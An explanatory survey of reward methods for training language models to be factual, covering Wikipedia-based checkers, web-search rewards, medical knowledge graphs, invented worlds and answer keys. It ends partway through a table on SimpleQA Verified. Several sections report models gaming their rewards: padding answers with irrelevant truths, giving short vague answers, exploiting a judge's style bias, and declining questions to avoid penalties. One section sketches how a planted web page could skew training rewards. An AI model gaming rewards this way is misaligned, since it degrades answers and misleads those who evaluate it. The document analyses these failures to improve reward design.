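The true error rate in Wikipedia could be higher or lower than 3.3%, because that figure measures how many facts are contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. If every contradiction involved one right statement and one wrong one, about half of the contradicted facts would be correct. Both statements can even be right if they use a term differently, and differing definitions account for 10.6% of the 331 contradicted facts in a larger collection by the same researchers. On the other hand, CLAIRE can't detect an error that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

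People also have to decide how much disagreement counts as a contradiction. According to one article, the 5-cent subway fare of 1904 was worth $2 in 2023 money, while another gives $1.70. Semnani and colleagues don't treat this as a contradiction, because the first figure may be rounded, but a strict checker would reject one of the two.

One remedy is to correct Wikipedia. In a trial with eight experienced Wikipedia editors, CLAIRE helped them find 64.7% more contradictions per hour than their usual tools. A training system could also search for contradictions this way and leave the contradicted claims out of the reward, although CLAIRE's accuracy suggests that it would miss many contradictions and discard some good claims.

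For the training methods described here, contradictions in Wikipedia may matter less than mistakes by the checker. The dual-fact reward model was wrong about 17% of the time on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims.

### Missing facts and old copies

Checking claims against Wikipedia can leave many more undecided than refuted. When Li and colleagues checked their 7-billion-parameter model's answers to one set of questions, 49% of the claims were supported, 13% were refuted and 38% were undecided. The questions were based on Wikipedia articles, so missing articles can't explain most of the undecided claims. Wikipedia may have omitted the fact, the search may have missed it, or the model may have invented a detail that no page mentions.

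The methods differ in how they treat claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. FActScore and KnowRL count them as unsupported, even if they are true. Li and Ng give them 0 and contradicted sentences −1, so a model scores better by inventing something obscure than by getting a well-known fact wrong. The dual-fact method leaves undecided claims out of its checklist and its reward model's training data. If the language model makes such a claim during training, the reward model has to estimate whether it is true.

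Ren and colleagues reduce the problem by matching each training question to Wikipedia articles about the people or things it mentions. This gives the checker more relevant evidence but leaves the model with little practice on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

Fixed copies of Wikipedia also go out of date, and KnowRL's is from November 2023. To avoid penalizing newer answers, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o remove questions containing words such as "now" or "latest". They told it to reject "Who is in charge of Libya now?" but accept "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?", although that answer could change too. Li and colleagues instead replaced the original FActScore copy, which they considered outdated, with one from July 2025. A newer copy helps until the facts change again, but scores from the two copies aren't strictly comparable.

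### Claims that lose their meaning

Splitting an answer into single claims can remove information needed to check them. Wikipedia's article on the gunmaker John Browning mentions his half-brother Jonathan, born in 1859. When Semnani and colleagues' program split the article into facts, one became "Jonathan Browning was born in 1859". But the Jonathan Browning who has his own article is John's father, born in 1805. A checker that finds the father's article would reject the true claim about the half-brother.

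Such problems may be common among the claims that a checker rejects. While building their larger collection, Semnani and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract facts from Wikipedia and kept 1,880 that seemed likely to be contradicted. Only 955 remained after people compared them with the original paragraphs. Badly extracted facts are more likely to look contradicted, so they probably make up a much smaller share of all extracted facts.

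The usual remedy is to write claims that make sense on their own, such as "Jonathan Browning, half-brother of the gunmaker John Browning, was born in 1859". VeriScore, a later claim-scoring method, gives its claim extractor the surrounding sentences and tells it to extract only verifiable claims. Li and colleagues trained an extractor on examples produced with Claimify, another method for writing clearer claims. CLAIRE handles the problem at a later stage by searching for details that distinguish people with the same name.

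Splitting a sentence into claims can hide an error in how the facts fit together, even when each claim is clear. For example, "After planning Brasília, Costa designed the ministry" is false, because his work on the ministry began in 1936 and his plan for Brasília dates from 1957. But the sentence could be split into two true claims, that he planned Brasília and that he designed the ministry. Li and Ng's method keeps the sentence whole, so its checker might detect that the order is wrong.

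## Web pages as the judge of whole answers

Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts many of a model's claims, and it is a poor place to look up how credit card interest works or what a beekeeper does all day. A checker that searches the whole web can find evidence on more subjects. Two groups have trained models this way, with different rewards. One reward is the share of an answer's claims that web pages support. The other is 1 if no retrieved passage contradicts the answer and 0 otherwise.

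### Paying for supported claims

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and runs a Google search for each one. A language model then decides whether the results support the claim. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and checks in parallel, although the checks alone used 32 GPUs.

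The share of supported claims, used alone, rewards a model for saying less, as FActScore does. A long answer with 16 of its 20 claims correct scores 0.8, while a short answer with only five claims, all correct, scores 1. Vague claims are also safer than precise ones, since "the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city" is harder to get wrong than a number of annual visits. And a true claim counts even if it is irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that few details about his work were available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

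The researchers therefore added terms for detail and relevance:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how heavily detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The 1 added to T prevents division by zero, but it also helps longer answers a little. A single correct claim scores 1/2, while five correct claims score 5/6, or 0.83. An answer with 16 correct claims out of 20 still scores lower, at 16/21, or 0.76. With λ at 0.01, the detail term adds only 0.02 to the five-claim answer and 0.03 to the 20-claim answer. With λ at 0.1, it adds 0.18 and 0.28, and the longer answer scores higher, 1.05 to 1.01. The relevance weight μ was 0.1, so winning the comparison added about as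 much to the score as ten percentage points of supported claims.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. All figures are averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers.

| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
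|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only the share of supported claims did not make answers less detailed here, possibly because of the added 1, but GPT-4o rated the answers worse. Adding the detail term raised both the share and the number of supported claims, yet GPT-4o rated the results even lower because the model was filling its answers with true generalities that had little to do with the question. The relevance term fixed this but slightly lowered accuracy. The main model leaves out the detail term, so its 23% gain in supported claims did not come from a reward for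 detail.

Most of the advantage over direct preference optimization (DPO), an older method that trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers, also comes from the relevance term. DPO reached nearly the same supported share, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the supported share alone raised this preference rate to 43.5%, and adding the relevance term raised it to 54.4%.

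The researchers print two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model's answer lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model's answer avoids such fabrications and gives the street address, but it includes several lines that would apply to almost any large hospital.

No people checked the answers because of the cost, according to the researchers, who cited an estimate of $4 per answer. They used different language models for VeriScore in training and in the final test, so the gains probably don't depend on the quirks of one model. But both versions searched Google, so an error on a web page could raise both the reward and the test score.

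### One contradiction and the reward is zero

The other reward is the binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), the method behind the whole-answer check that Chen, Asai and colleagues introduced. It needs no claim splitting and no searching of the web during training:

1. Before training, GPT-4.1 picks out real user questions whose answers contain checkable facts. A Google search supplies up to ten pages for each question, and the researchers discard questions with fewer than three reliable pages.
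2. During training, the model writes eight answers to each question. For each answer, a program that matches words retrieves eight passages of up to 512 tokens from the stored pages.
3. Qwen3-32B reads the question, the answer and the passages in one pass and looks for a contradiction.

The biography of Lúcio Costa shows how the two rewards differ. Of its ten claims, eight had support, one gave the wrong year of death, and one, that he was a keen chess player, had no evidence either way. VeriScore's share, with 1 added to the denominator, would be 8/11, or 0.73. Binary RAR would give 0 because of the wrong year. If the model removes the year, the share rises to 8/10 and Binary RAR gives 1. Removing the chess claim as well raises the share to 8/9 but leaves Binary RAR at 1.

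Padding an answer with irrelevant truths can raise its share. An answer with nine supported claims and one error has a share of 9/11, or 0.82. Adding ten irrelevant truths would raise it to 19/21, or 0.90, while Binary RAR would still give 0.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also show mathematically that their reward makes answers with errors less likely without changing the distribution of error-free answers. The reason lies in the penalty for drifting from the original model. If this penalty has weight β, the best possible outcome of training is

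new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Every answer that passes gets a reward of 1, so training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. If the original model was twice as likely to write a particular detailed correct answer as a brief one, the trained model will be too. A reward based on the share of each answer that is supported would multiply their probabilities by different factors whenever those shares differed.

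Answers may still get shorter, because long answers have more chances to fail. Suppose the original model writes five claims half the time and 20 claims the other half, and each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. A five-claim answer is free of errors 77% of the time and a 20-claim answer 36% of the time. If training removed every answer with an error and changed nothing else, 68% of the remaining answers would have five claims.

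The result also describes an ideal end point, which real training may not reach. In the researchers' experiments, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers when the penalty weight was 0.001, and they had to raise the weight to 0.003 to prevent this. In their summary for general readers, they claim that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers, but this is true only if the penalty is strong enough.

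### Accuracy and informativeness

The table gives the main results for Qwen3-8B. PopQA consists of short questions about people and things of varying fame. AlpacaEval tests general quality by having a language model compare answers with those of a reference model.

| Measure | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
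| Wrong answers on PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers on GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

Chen, Asai and colleagues report the change in the first row as a 39.3% reduction. Wrong answers fell by 44.4 percentage points on PopQA (62% fewer) and by 21.7 points on GPQA (43% fewer). The AlpacaEval score fell by about 1.5% with Binary RAR and by about 23% with the VeriScore reward.

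On biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the drop was in incorrect claims. This is the best evidence that Binary RAR can cut errors without cutting information, and it shows why length is a poor measure of how informative an answer is.

"I don't know" contradicts no web page and so earns a reward of 1. On short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time on PopQA and 27.5% on GPQA. The published rates imply that right answers fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than the original's, which suggests that the drop did not come from lost knowledge.

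The comparison with VeriScore is less decisive than the table suggests. The VeriScore reward in this experiment appears to have had no relevance term, which prevented a similar loss of quality in the Llama experiments. Training with it also ran for half as many steps, because the researchers stopped it before quality fell further. The table therefore supports Binary RAR over a claim score without a relevance term, but it doesn't show that Binary RAR would beat the fuller reward used on Llama.

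The researchers also tested which feature of Binary RAR mattered. When they rewarded the share of claims that no passage contradicted, the model learned to add true statements of little relevance. Converting VeriScore to a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 still lowered quality. When they used the same checking model to rate answers from 0 to 10, the trained model exploited the checking model's bias toward certain styles. Checking for contradictions was therefore not enough without an all-or-nothing verdict on the whole answer.

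### A less favourable comparison

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares both rewards with its own method, which uses VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps, and the model learns by supervised training to produce the labels and the rewritten answer. The method uses web evidence to create training examples, not as a reward.

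Their score is an F1 that combines the share of claims that are supported with recall. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 1. The figures below are averages over five sets of questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 | 63.23 |
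| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 | 69.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 | 73.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 | 71.79 |

Both rewards raised Llama's score by about 6.5 points but barely changed the scores of the two smaller Qwen models. The difference between the two rewards was less than a point on every model. A further stage of training, in which a larger model guided the smaller ones, brought Qwen3-8B's score to 70.63 with the labelled-step method. Training Qwen3-8B to decline questions it was likely to get wrong cut its score to 30.24, because refusing to write a biography also leaves out the facts the model would have got right.

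Binary RAR's earlier results would have improved even under a score that counts informativeness, so such a score doesn't seem to explain its poor showing here. If an answer has S supported claims out of T, and K is the expected number, F1 is 2S ÷ (T + K) when S is below K. With K at 20, the average counts for biographies in the Binary RAR experiments would give about 0.35 before training and 0.51 after. Luo and colleagues found 39.90 before and 40.05 after on their biographies, using the same base model. Their experiments had different training questions and a different checker, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. The size of Binary RAR's benefit on long answers is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison.

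### Unsupported claims and false alarms

Binary RAR passes an invented claim if no retrieved passage addresses it. It checks every claim in the answer against only eight passages of 512 tokens, about 3,000 words in total. The pages come from a search on the question, so they may not mention an unexpected detail such as a hobby or a minor award. VeriScore searches for each claim separately and counts such invented claims as unsupported.

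In principle, Binary RAR could therefore teach a model to replace errors that the pages contradict with errors that they don't. This does not seem to have happened on a large scale. The researchers trained the model to avoid contradicting the pages, but they tested its long answers with FActScore, which counts a claim as correct only if a source supports it, and unsupported claims fell sharply. The drift penalty probably helped, since it would have discouraged a model that rarely made up hobbies before training from starting to do so.

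The opposite risk is that a correct answer fails because a page is wrong. This risk grows with the answer's length. Suppose that 3.3% of true facts meet a contradiction, the rate estimated for Wikipedia, and that the contradictions are independent and the search always finds them. A correct answer with 20 claims would then pass with probability 0.967²⁰, or 0.51, and fail about 49% of the time. A correct answer with five claims would fail about 15% of the time. At the ends of the estimate's confidence interval, 1.6% and 5.0%, the 20-claim answer would fail 28% and 64% of the time, respectively.

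Real failures from this cause should be rarer, because most contradictions will not appear in just eight passages. The figures also exclude errors by the checking model, which could add more false alarms. The effect of length still carries over, because a longer answer is more likely to lose its reward even when every claim in it is true. These false rejections therefore push the model towards shorter answers.

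A wrong page also affects all the answers to its question, so the contradictions aren't independent. If the page has the wrong birth year and all eight sampled biographies give the right one, all eight score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If only four of them give the birth year, those four score 0 and the others can score 1, so the model learns to leave out a true fact. With VeriScore, the same mistake would lower the score of a 20-claim answer by about 0.05.

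### Who decides that a page is reliable

Both rewards rely mostly on Google's ranking to choose sources. VeriScore passes the top results for each claim to a language model. Binary RAR requires at least three reliable pages per question, but the ten pages for a question can still include a bad one. The checking model is told to treat the search results as the factual baseline. It isn't asked to weigh a hospital's own site against an anonymous blog, so a contradiction from either is enough for a score of 0.

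This also gives anyone who wants to influence the training a way to try. Suppose a company was founded in 1998 and says so on its own site, but a rival publishes a page that gives the year as 1989. If the search returns both pages, the two rewards go wrong in different ways.

| The answer gives | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 (true) | Supported if the checker relies on the company's page | 0 |
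| 1989 (false) | Supported if the checker relies on the planted page | 0 |
| No year | No effect | 1, if nothing else is wrong |

With VeriScore, a planted page can lead to credit for a false claim, and a search for that exact claim is likely to find the page. With Binary RAR, the planted page mainly suppresses the true claim, and training teaches the model to avoid the subject. If the search returns only the planted page, Binary RAR rewards the false year too. These outcomes follow from the two rules, not from experiments. The errors would be systematic, since the same page would affect the grade every time the question came up.

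When the pages are stored in advance, a page planted after the collection date can't affect the reward, and the developer can inspect the stored pages or remove a site that turns out to be unreliable. VeriScore searches during training, so its evidence can change from one day to the next, and a developer who wants to audit a reward must have saved the results of every search.

Another approach is to weigh all the retrieved passages together rather than let one decide. *FactReasoner* (2025) represents the logical relations among an answer's claims and the passages as a network, then calculates how probable each claim is given all of them. On several test sets, it judged claims more accurately than methods that simply ask a language model for a verdict. A single planted page should have less influence on such a calculation, though ten pages that copy one another could still be counted as independent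 sources.

Developers can also replace the search engine with a fixed collection of documents. Lyu and colleagues (2026) released one called CompactDS in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*. It outperformed Google Search as a source of evidence for answering difficult questions, but they did not test it as a source of rewards. With a fixed collection, two laboratories can grade an answer against the same evidence and trace a wrong reward to a particular document, but the people who assemble the collection have to decide which documents to include.

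## A medical knowledge graph and an invented world as databases of fact

Checking an answer against web pages requires a language model that reads prose and sometimes misreads it. A knowledge graph instead stores facts as separate statements, which a simple program can look up. Each statement, or triple, has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (aspirin, may treat, heart attack). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so triples join into paths:

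diabetes mellitus → predisposes to → kidney diseases → causes → anaemia

From this two-step path, a program can work out that diabetes may lead to anaemia, even if no single triple links them.

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is an unusually large and carefully curated database of medical knowledge. Its curators merged many medical vocabularies and gave each concept one identifier, so "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" all lead to the same entry. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) used a graph based on UMLS to train models to answer medical questions.

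### Turning paths into questions

The questions come from a method that Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, had developed:

1. A program picks a starting concept, favouring those it has seldom used, and follows random links for one to three steps.
2. A language model turns the path into a short patient case and a multiple-choice question with one right answer and three wrong ones.
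3. A stronger model writes out reasoning that follows the path to the answer.
4. Two models, one of which also wrote the question, judge whether the answer follows from the path and whether the path supports the reasoning. The program keeps the question only if both approve.

For the path above, the case might describe a patient with long-standing diabetes and a low red blood cell count. The model being trained would have to infer the kidney disease.

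The ground truth is therefore only partly curated. Experts supplied the path, but a language model wrote the question and chose the right option, and these don't always match the path. In one published example, the path runs from a rare lung disease to high blood pressure in the lungs, then to a treatment, nitric oxide. But nitric oxide isn't among the options, and the right answer is another drug, sildenafil.

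### Rewarding the path as well as the answer

Kansal and Jha's reward adds an answer score and a path score. The answer score is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The path score depends on coverage, the share of the words in the path's concept names that appear in the model's reasoning:

path score = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two of the words appear

The maximum is 1.5, and repetitive text lowers the score. The diabetes path has five such words: diabetes, mellitus, kidney, diseases and anaemia.

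| Words in the reasoning | Path score | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Diabetes, kidney, anaemia | 1.02 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| None | 0 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

The formula scores a wrong answer that names the whole path higher than a right answer that names none of it. This should be rare, because most responses repeat some words from the question. More seriously, the formula counts only words from the concept names and ignores the relations between them, although the paper's outline of the algorithm describes checking whole triples. "Anaemia causes kidney diseases, which protect against diabetes mellitus" would therefore get the full path score.

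*Kongzi* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Chinese history with a reward that covers relations as well as concepts. The method extracts both from each response and compares them with a graph checked by experts. Missing concepts and reversed relations lower the reward. Three language models used as judges rated the 7-billion-parameter version 7.5 to 12.1 points higher for historical accuracy after reinforcement learning. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the graph from that of reinforcement learning in general, and the extraction step can introduce errors.

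### Why fine-tuning comes first

A model that doesn't know that kidney disease can cause anaemia will rarely write reasoning that follows the diabetes path, so reinforcement learning has little such reasoning to strengthen. Kansal and Jha therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on the written reasoning and answers for 19,660 questions, then used GRPO on another 5,000.

They compared rewards on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using ICD-Bench as the test. Dedhia and colleagues had generated its 3,675 questions from the same graph.

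| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.98% |
| Reinforcement learning only, answer score | 70.18% |
| Reinforcement learning only, path and answer scores | 68.41% |
| Fine-tuning only | 70.86% |
| Both stages, path score | 79.29% |
| Both stages, answer score (1 or 0) | 79.46% |
| Both stages, answer score (0.1 or −1) | 79.54% |
| Both stages, path and answer scores (1 or 0) | 68.03% |
| Both stages, path and answer scores (0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |

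The rows for reinforcement learning alone use all 24,660 questions. No version of reinforcement learning alone did better than fine-tuning alone, but most versions that combined the two stages did much better. A further run, which added rewards for well-organized reasoning and for similarity to the written reasoning, fell to 55.21%.

The path score's contribution appears small. Reinforcement learning with only the answer score raised accuracy by 8.7 points, and including the path score raised it by another 2.7.

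Even that smaller gain is uncertain. The effect of a scoring scale under GRPO depends on the difference between its scores for right and wrong answers, which is 1 with scores of 1 and 0, and 1.1 with scores of 0.1 and −1. The two scales should therefore have nearly the same effect, as they did when Kansal and Jha used the answer score alone. When they included the path score, however, the results differed by 14 points. Kansal and Jha credit the penalty for wrong answers, but it changes the advantages too little to explain such a gap. If chance differences between training runs caused the gap, they could also have caused the 2.7-point gain.

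The path score alone, which never checks the final answer, also worked surprisingly well, matching the answer score. Kansal and Jha take this as evidence that the graph is a sufficient guide. But even random rewards have raised Qwen models' scores on some mathematics tests. A useful control would reward words from an unrelated question's path.

### Longer paths and larger models

Kansal and Jha then applied the best recipe to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It reached 83.62% on ICD-Bench, compared with 75.95% for the same model after fine-tuning on all 24,660 questions. The training paths had one to three steps and the test paths had two to five. On test questions with longer paths than any in training, the lead over fine-tuning alone was 7.5 percentage points for four steps and 11.1 for five.

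The model did best on five-step questions, answering 201 of 225 correctly (89.33%). It also outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two much larger general models from late 2025, whose accuracy levelled off or fell on longer paths. Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts.

Memorized chains don't seem to explain these results. Only 1% of the test questions shared a chain of three triples with a training question, and the model did slightly worse on those than on questions that shared none.

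A question built from a five-step path through the knowledge graph may not need five steps of reasoning. In one printed example, the path passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, and the question asks what to consider before giving muscle-building drugs to a 17-year-old with bone cancer. The model picks the right option, the risk of birth defects, though neither the question nor its reasoning mentions brain tumours or hydroxycarbamide. Its reasoning also falsely states that a 17-year-old is not yet of childbearing age, an error the reward would not have penalized.

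The comparison with fine-tuning is also imperfect, because fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, while reinforcement learning changed the whole model. When Kansal and Jha limited reinforcement learning to the added weights, the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 66.75%.

The test also favours models trained this way, because the same method produced the training and test questions. A model can learn patterns in how the questions are written along with the medicine. Kansal and Jha report results only on ICD-Bench, but Dedhia and colleagues tested an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on similar questions, on outside benchmarks. On ICD-Bench, their fine-tuned models beat other openly available models by 10 to 20 points. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 82.72%, down from 85.62% before fine-tuning.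 It gained 5 points on PubMedQA, which draws on research abstracts, and less than 2 on two other tests.

### Closed and open worlds

Any checker that uses a database needs a rule for statements that aren't in it. In a closed world, a missing statement is false. An airline's booking system works this way, since a passenger with no booking record has no booking. A medical graph describes an open world, where a missing statement may still be true, because its curators can't have entered every treatment and researchers keep finding new ones.

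Suppose a model has to name a treatment for high blood pressure in the lungs in its own words. The graph contains a triple for nitric oxide but none for sildenafil, which doctors also prescribe. A checker that treats the graph as complete scores nitric oxide 1 and sildenafil 0. If four of eight sampled answers name each drug, each sildenafil answer gets an advantage of −1, and training makes a true answer less likely.

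A checker that treats facts missing from the graph as unknown, rather than false, would not mark sildenafil as right or wrong. This avoids rejecting a true answer, but the checker would not reject an invented drug either. The same choice arises with checkers based on Wikipedia when no article supports or contradicts a claim.

A relation that allows only one value is safe to treat as closed, even in an incomplete graph. A person has only one date of birth, so if the recorded date is correct, every other date is wrong. The same reasoning fails for treatments, because a disease can have several and the graph may not record them all.

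Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem, because the checker only compares letters. The path score reintroduces some of it by accepting only one route to the answer. In another of Dedhia and colleagues' examples, the path leads from a contraceptive hormone through stroke to gliosis, a kind of scarring in the brain. Their model picked gliosis but explained it mainly by the patient's migraines. Under Kansal and Jha's formula, a response that explained gliosis this way without naming stroke would match two of the four path words (ethinylestradiol, cerebrovascular, accident and gliosis) and get a path score of 0.9 instead of 1.5, even if the explanation were sound.

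### What a triple leaves out

The triple (aspirin, may treat, heart attack) omits the dose, how soon the patient needs it and who shouldn't take it. It has no date, so it could remain in the graph after medical advice changes. The word "may" could cover anything from a standard therapy to a drug that helped in one small trial. A checker that uses only this triple would approve aspirin for a patient who is allergic to it.

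In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from biology, where a drug may increase or decrease a gene's activity depending on the context. They add that much medical knowledge is not established fact. A graph can hold such details if each treatment becomes a concept with its own triples for dose, date and evidence. One fact then takes several triples, which the checker has to read together.

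Uncertainty also builds up along a path. If each step holds for 30% of patients, independently of the others, a two-step path holds for 9% and a five-step path for about 0.2%, even though every triple in both paths is true. This may be one reason Dedhia and colleagues found that paths of more than three steps often ran through weak or meaningless relations. They left these longer paths out of training and kept the few good ones for testing.

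### PhantomWiki and invented facts

A database can be complete if the world it describes is invented. In *PhantomWiki*, Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that creates a fictional population. It generates family trees, links people at random as friends, and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. Fixed templates then turn the facts into short articles with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The researchers also tried having a language model write the articles, but it introduced factual errors.

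The program writes each question together with a matching query in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Suppose a small world contains these facts:

- David's hobby is birdwatching.
- David's friend is Alice.
- Alice's sister is Ruth.
- Ruth's sons are Tom and Leo.

The question is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" A rule in the program defines a nephew as a sibling's son. The query finds David from his hobby, then his friend Alice, then Alice's sibling Ruth, and returns Ruth's sons, Tom and Leo. A model that answers only "Tom" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67.

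The closed-world assumption holds here by construction. If the program can't derive that Max is Alice's nephew, he isn't, because the population has no facts outside the database. The checker can also grade questions that can't be answered from an incomplete graph, such as "How many brothers does David have?" If the program finds none, the answer is 0, whereas the same search of a real encyclopedia would show only that no article mentions a brother.

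A model can't have memorized a newly generated world. A world of 50 people has 1,225 possible friendships, and so more than 10³⁶⁸ possible friendship networks. A published world could still end up in training data, but a developer can generate another, which takes about six minutes even for 100,000 people. Gong and colleagues did not test resistance to memorization experimentally, leaving that to later work.

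Because the facts are new, PhantomWiki can test reasoning and searching without interference from what a model already knows. Questions that involve more relationships require longer reasoning, and adding people makes the right articles harder to find. The table shows average F1 scores, in percent, for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| People | All articles in the prompt | One search before answering | Searching step by step |
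|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 14.1 | 38.7 |
| 500 | 41.0 | 7.3 | 37.4 |
| 5,000 | Too long | 7.0 | 36.9 |

A single search does badly because the question doesn't contain the names needed to find the later articles. The model has to read David's article to learn about Alice, then Alice's to learn about Ruth.

Researchers have since used invented worlds for training. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) puts the articles in a search index so an agent can practise looking up one person after another. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on PhantomWiki and other generated problems improved results on five benchmarks that require combining facts from several passages. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format. Training on real questions of the same kind as the test worked better than training on the generated problems.

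These results suggest that a model can learn how to combine facts by training on an invented world. It can't learn facts about the real world there, such as which drugs treat a disease. It also doesn't get practice with unreliable sources, since every article is true, up to date and written in the same few sentence patterns. Some habits that work in PhantomWiki could do harm elsewhere. For example, a model that has learned to answer "0" when no article lists a brother would be wrong about many real people.

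### Cyc and two proposals for richer databases

Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat founded in 1984, is the best-known attempt to write down general knowledge in a form that programs can reason with. It goes well beyond triples, for example by dividing knowledge into "microtheories" so that a statement can hold in some contexts but not others. Chaudhri and colleagues, who took part in a 2025 workshop of more than 50 researchers, argue that AI still needs a trusted resource of this kind.

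Chaudhri and colleagues argue that no large community grew up around Cyc because its owners restricted access and the free version contained only a small part of the database. The workshop therefore favoured an open resource under a permissive licence, run by a nonprofit foundation and organized around tasks that engineers want to do. Each piece of knowledge would include its source and the context in which it applies. They also note that earlier efforts to formalize basic knowledge relied on a few exceptionally gifted people. They want repeatable methods that many contributors can follow, with language models drafting entries and people checking them.

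*Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a format for recording such limits one concept at a time. A card lists the relevant concepts and relations, the rule that connects them, the source of each claim, the expert who approved it and the version. It also states when the rule stops applying. In Ferreira's example, strong vibration and a rising number of metal particles in the oil indicate a damaged bearing in a wind turbine. If someone greased the bearing within the past 48 hours, the vibration reading is unreliable, so the card gives no diagnosis and a person has to decide.

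A training system could use such a condition to withhold a reward instead of marking an answer wrong, and use the version to find rewards based on outdated advice. Neither proposal tests this. Chaudhri and colleagues describe a plan, while Ferreira offers a draft format and a few prototype cards from the energy and pharmaceutical industries. Each card also needs an expert's approval, so covering a field as large as medicine would be slow.

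## Answer keys and the reward for saying "I don't know"

An answer key is much smaller than a knowledge graph, so people can check every entry. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, shows how much work a good key takes and which errors remain afterward.

### How people build a key

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made SimpleQA. Annotators wrote each question with an answer and a link to a supporting page. The question had to have a "single, indisputable answer" that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails this test because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the annotator had to ask "which city" or "which company". To keep the questions hard, annotators could use only those that OpenAI's models got wrong in at least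 one of four attempts.

A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched, the second annotator agreed that the answer was indisputable and permanent, and the sources came from at least two websites.

These rules remove disputed questions before grading starts. An annotator could ask when a war began but not who was to blame for it, so a high score on SimpleQA doesn't show that a model handles disagreement well. Later answer keys have similar rules. The recall questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) cover only facts that are stable or tied to a date, and Wikipedia must support every answer.

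To estimate how many errors remained, OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Fifteen were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's, which left 28 faults in the key, or about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Reputable sources also disagreed, for example about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. The true rate could be higher, because three people who rely on the same mistaken page will agree, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

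### What the revision removed

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
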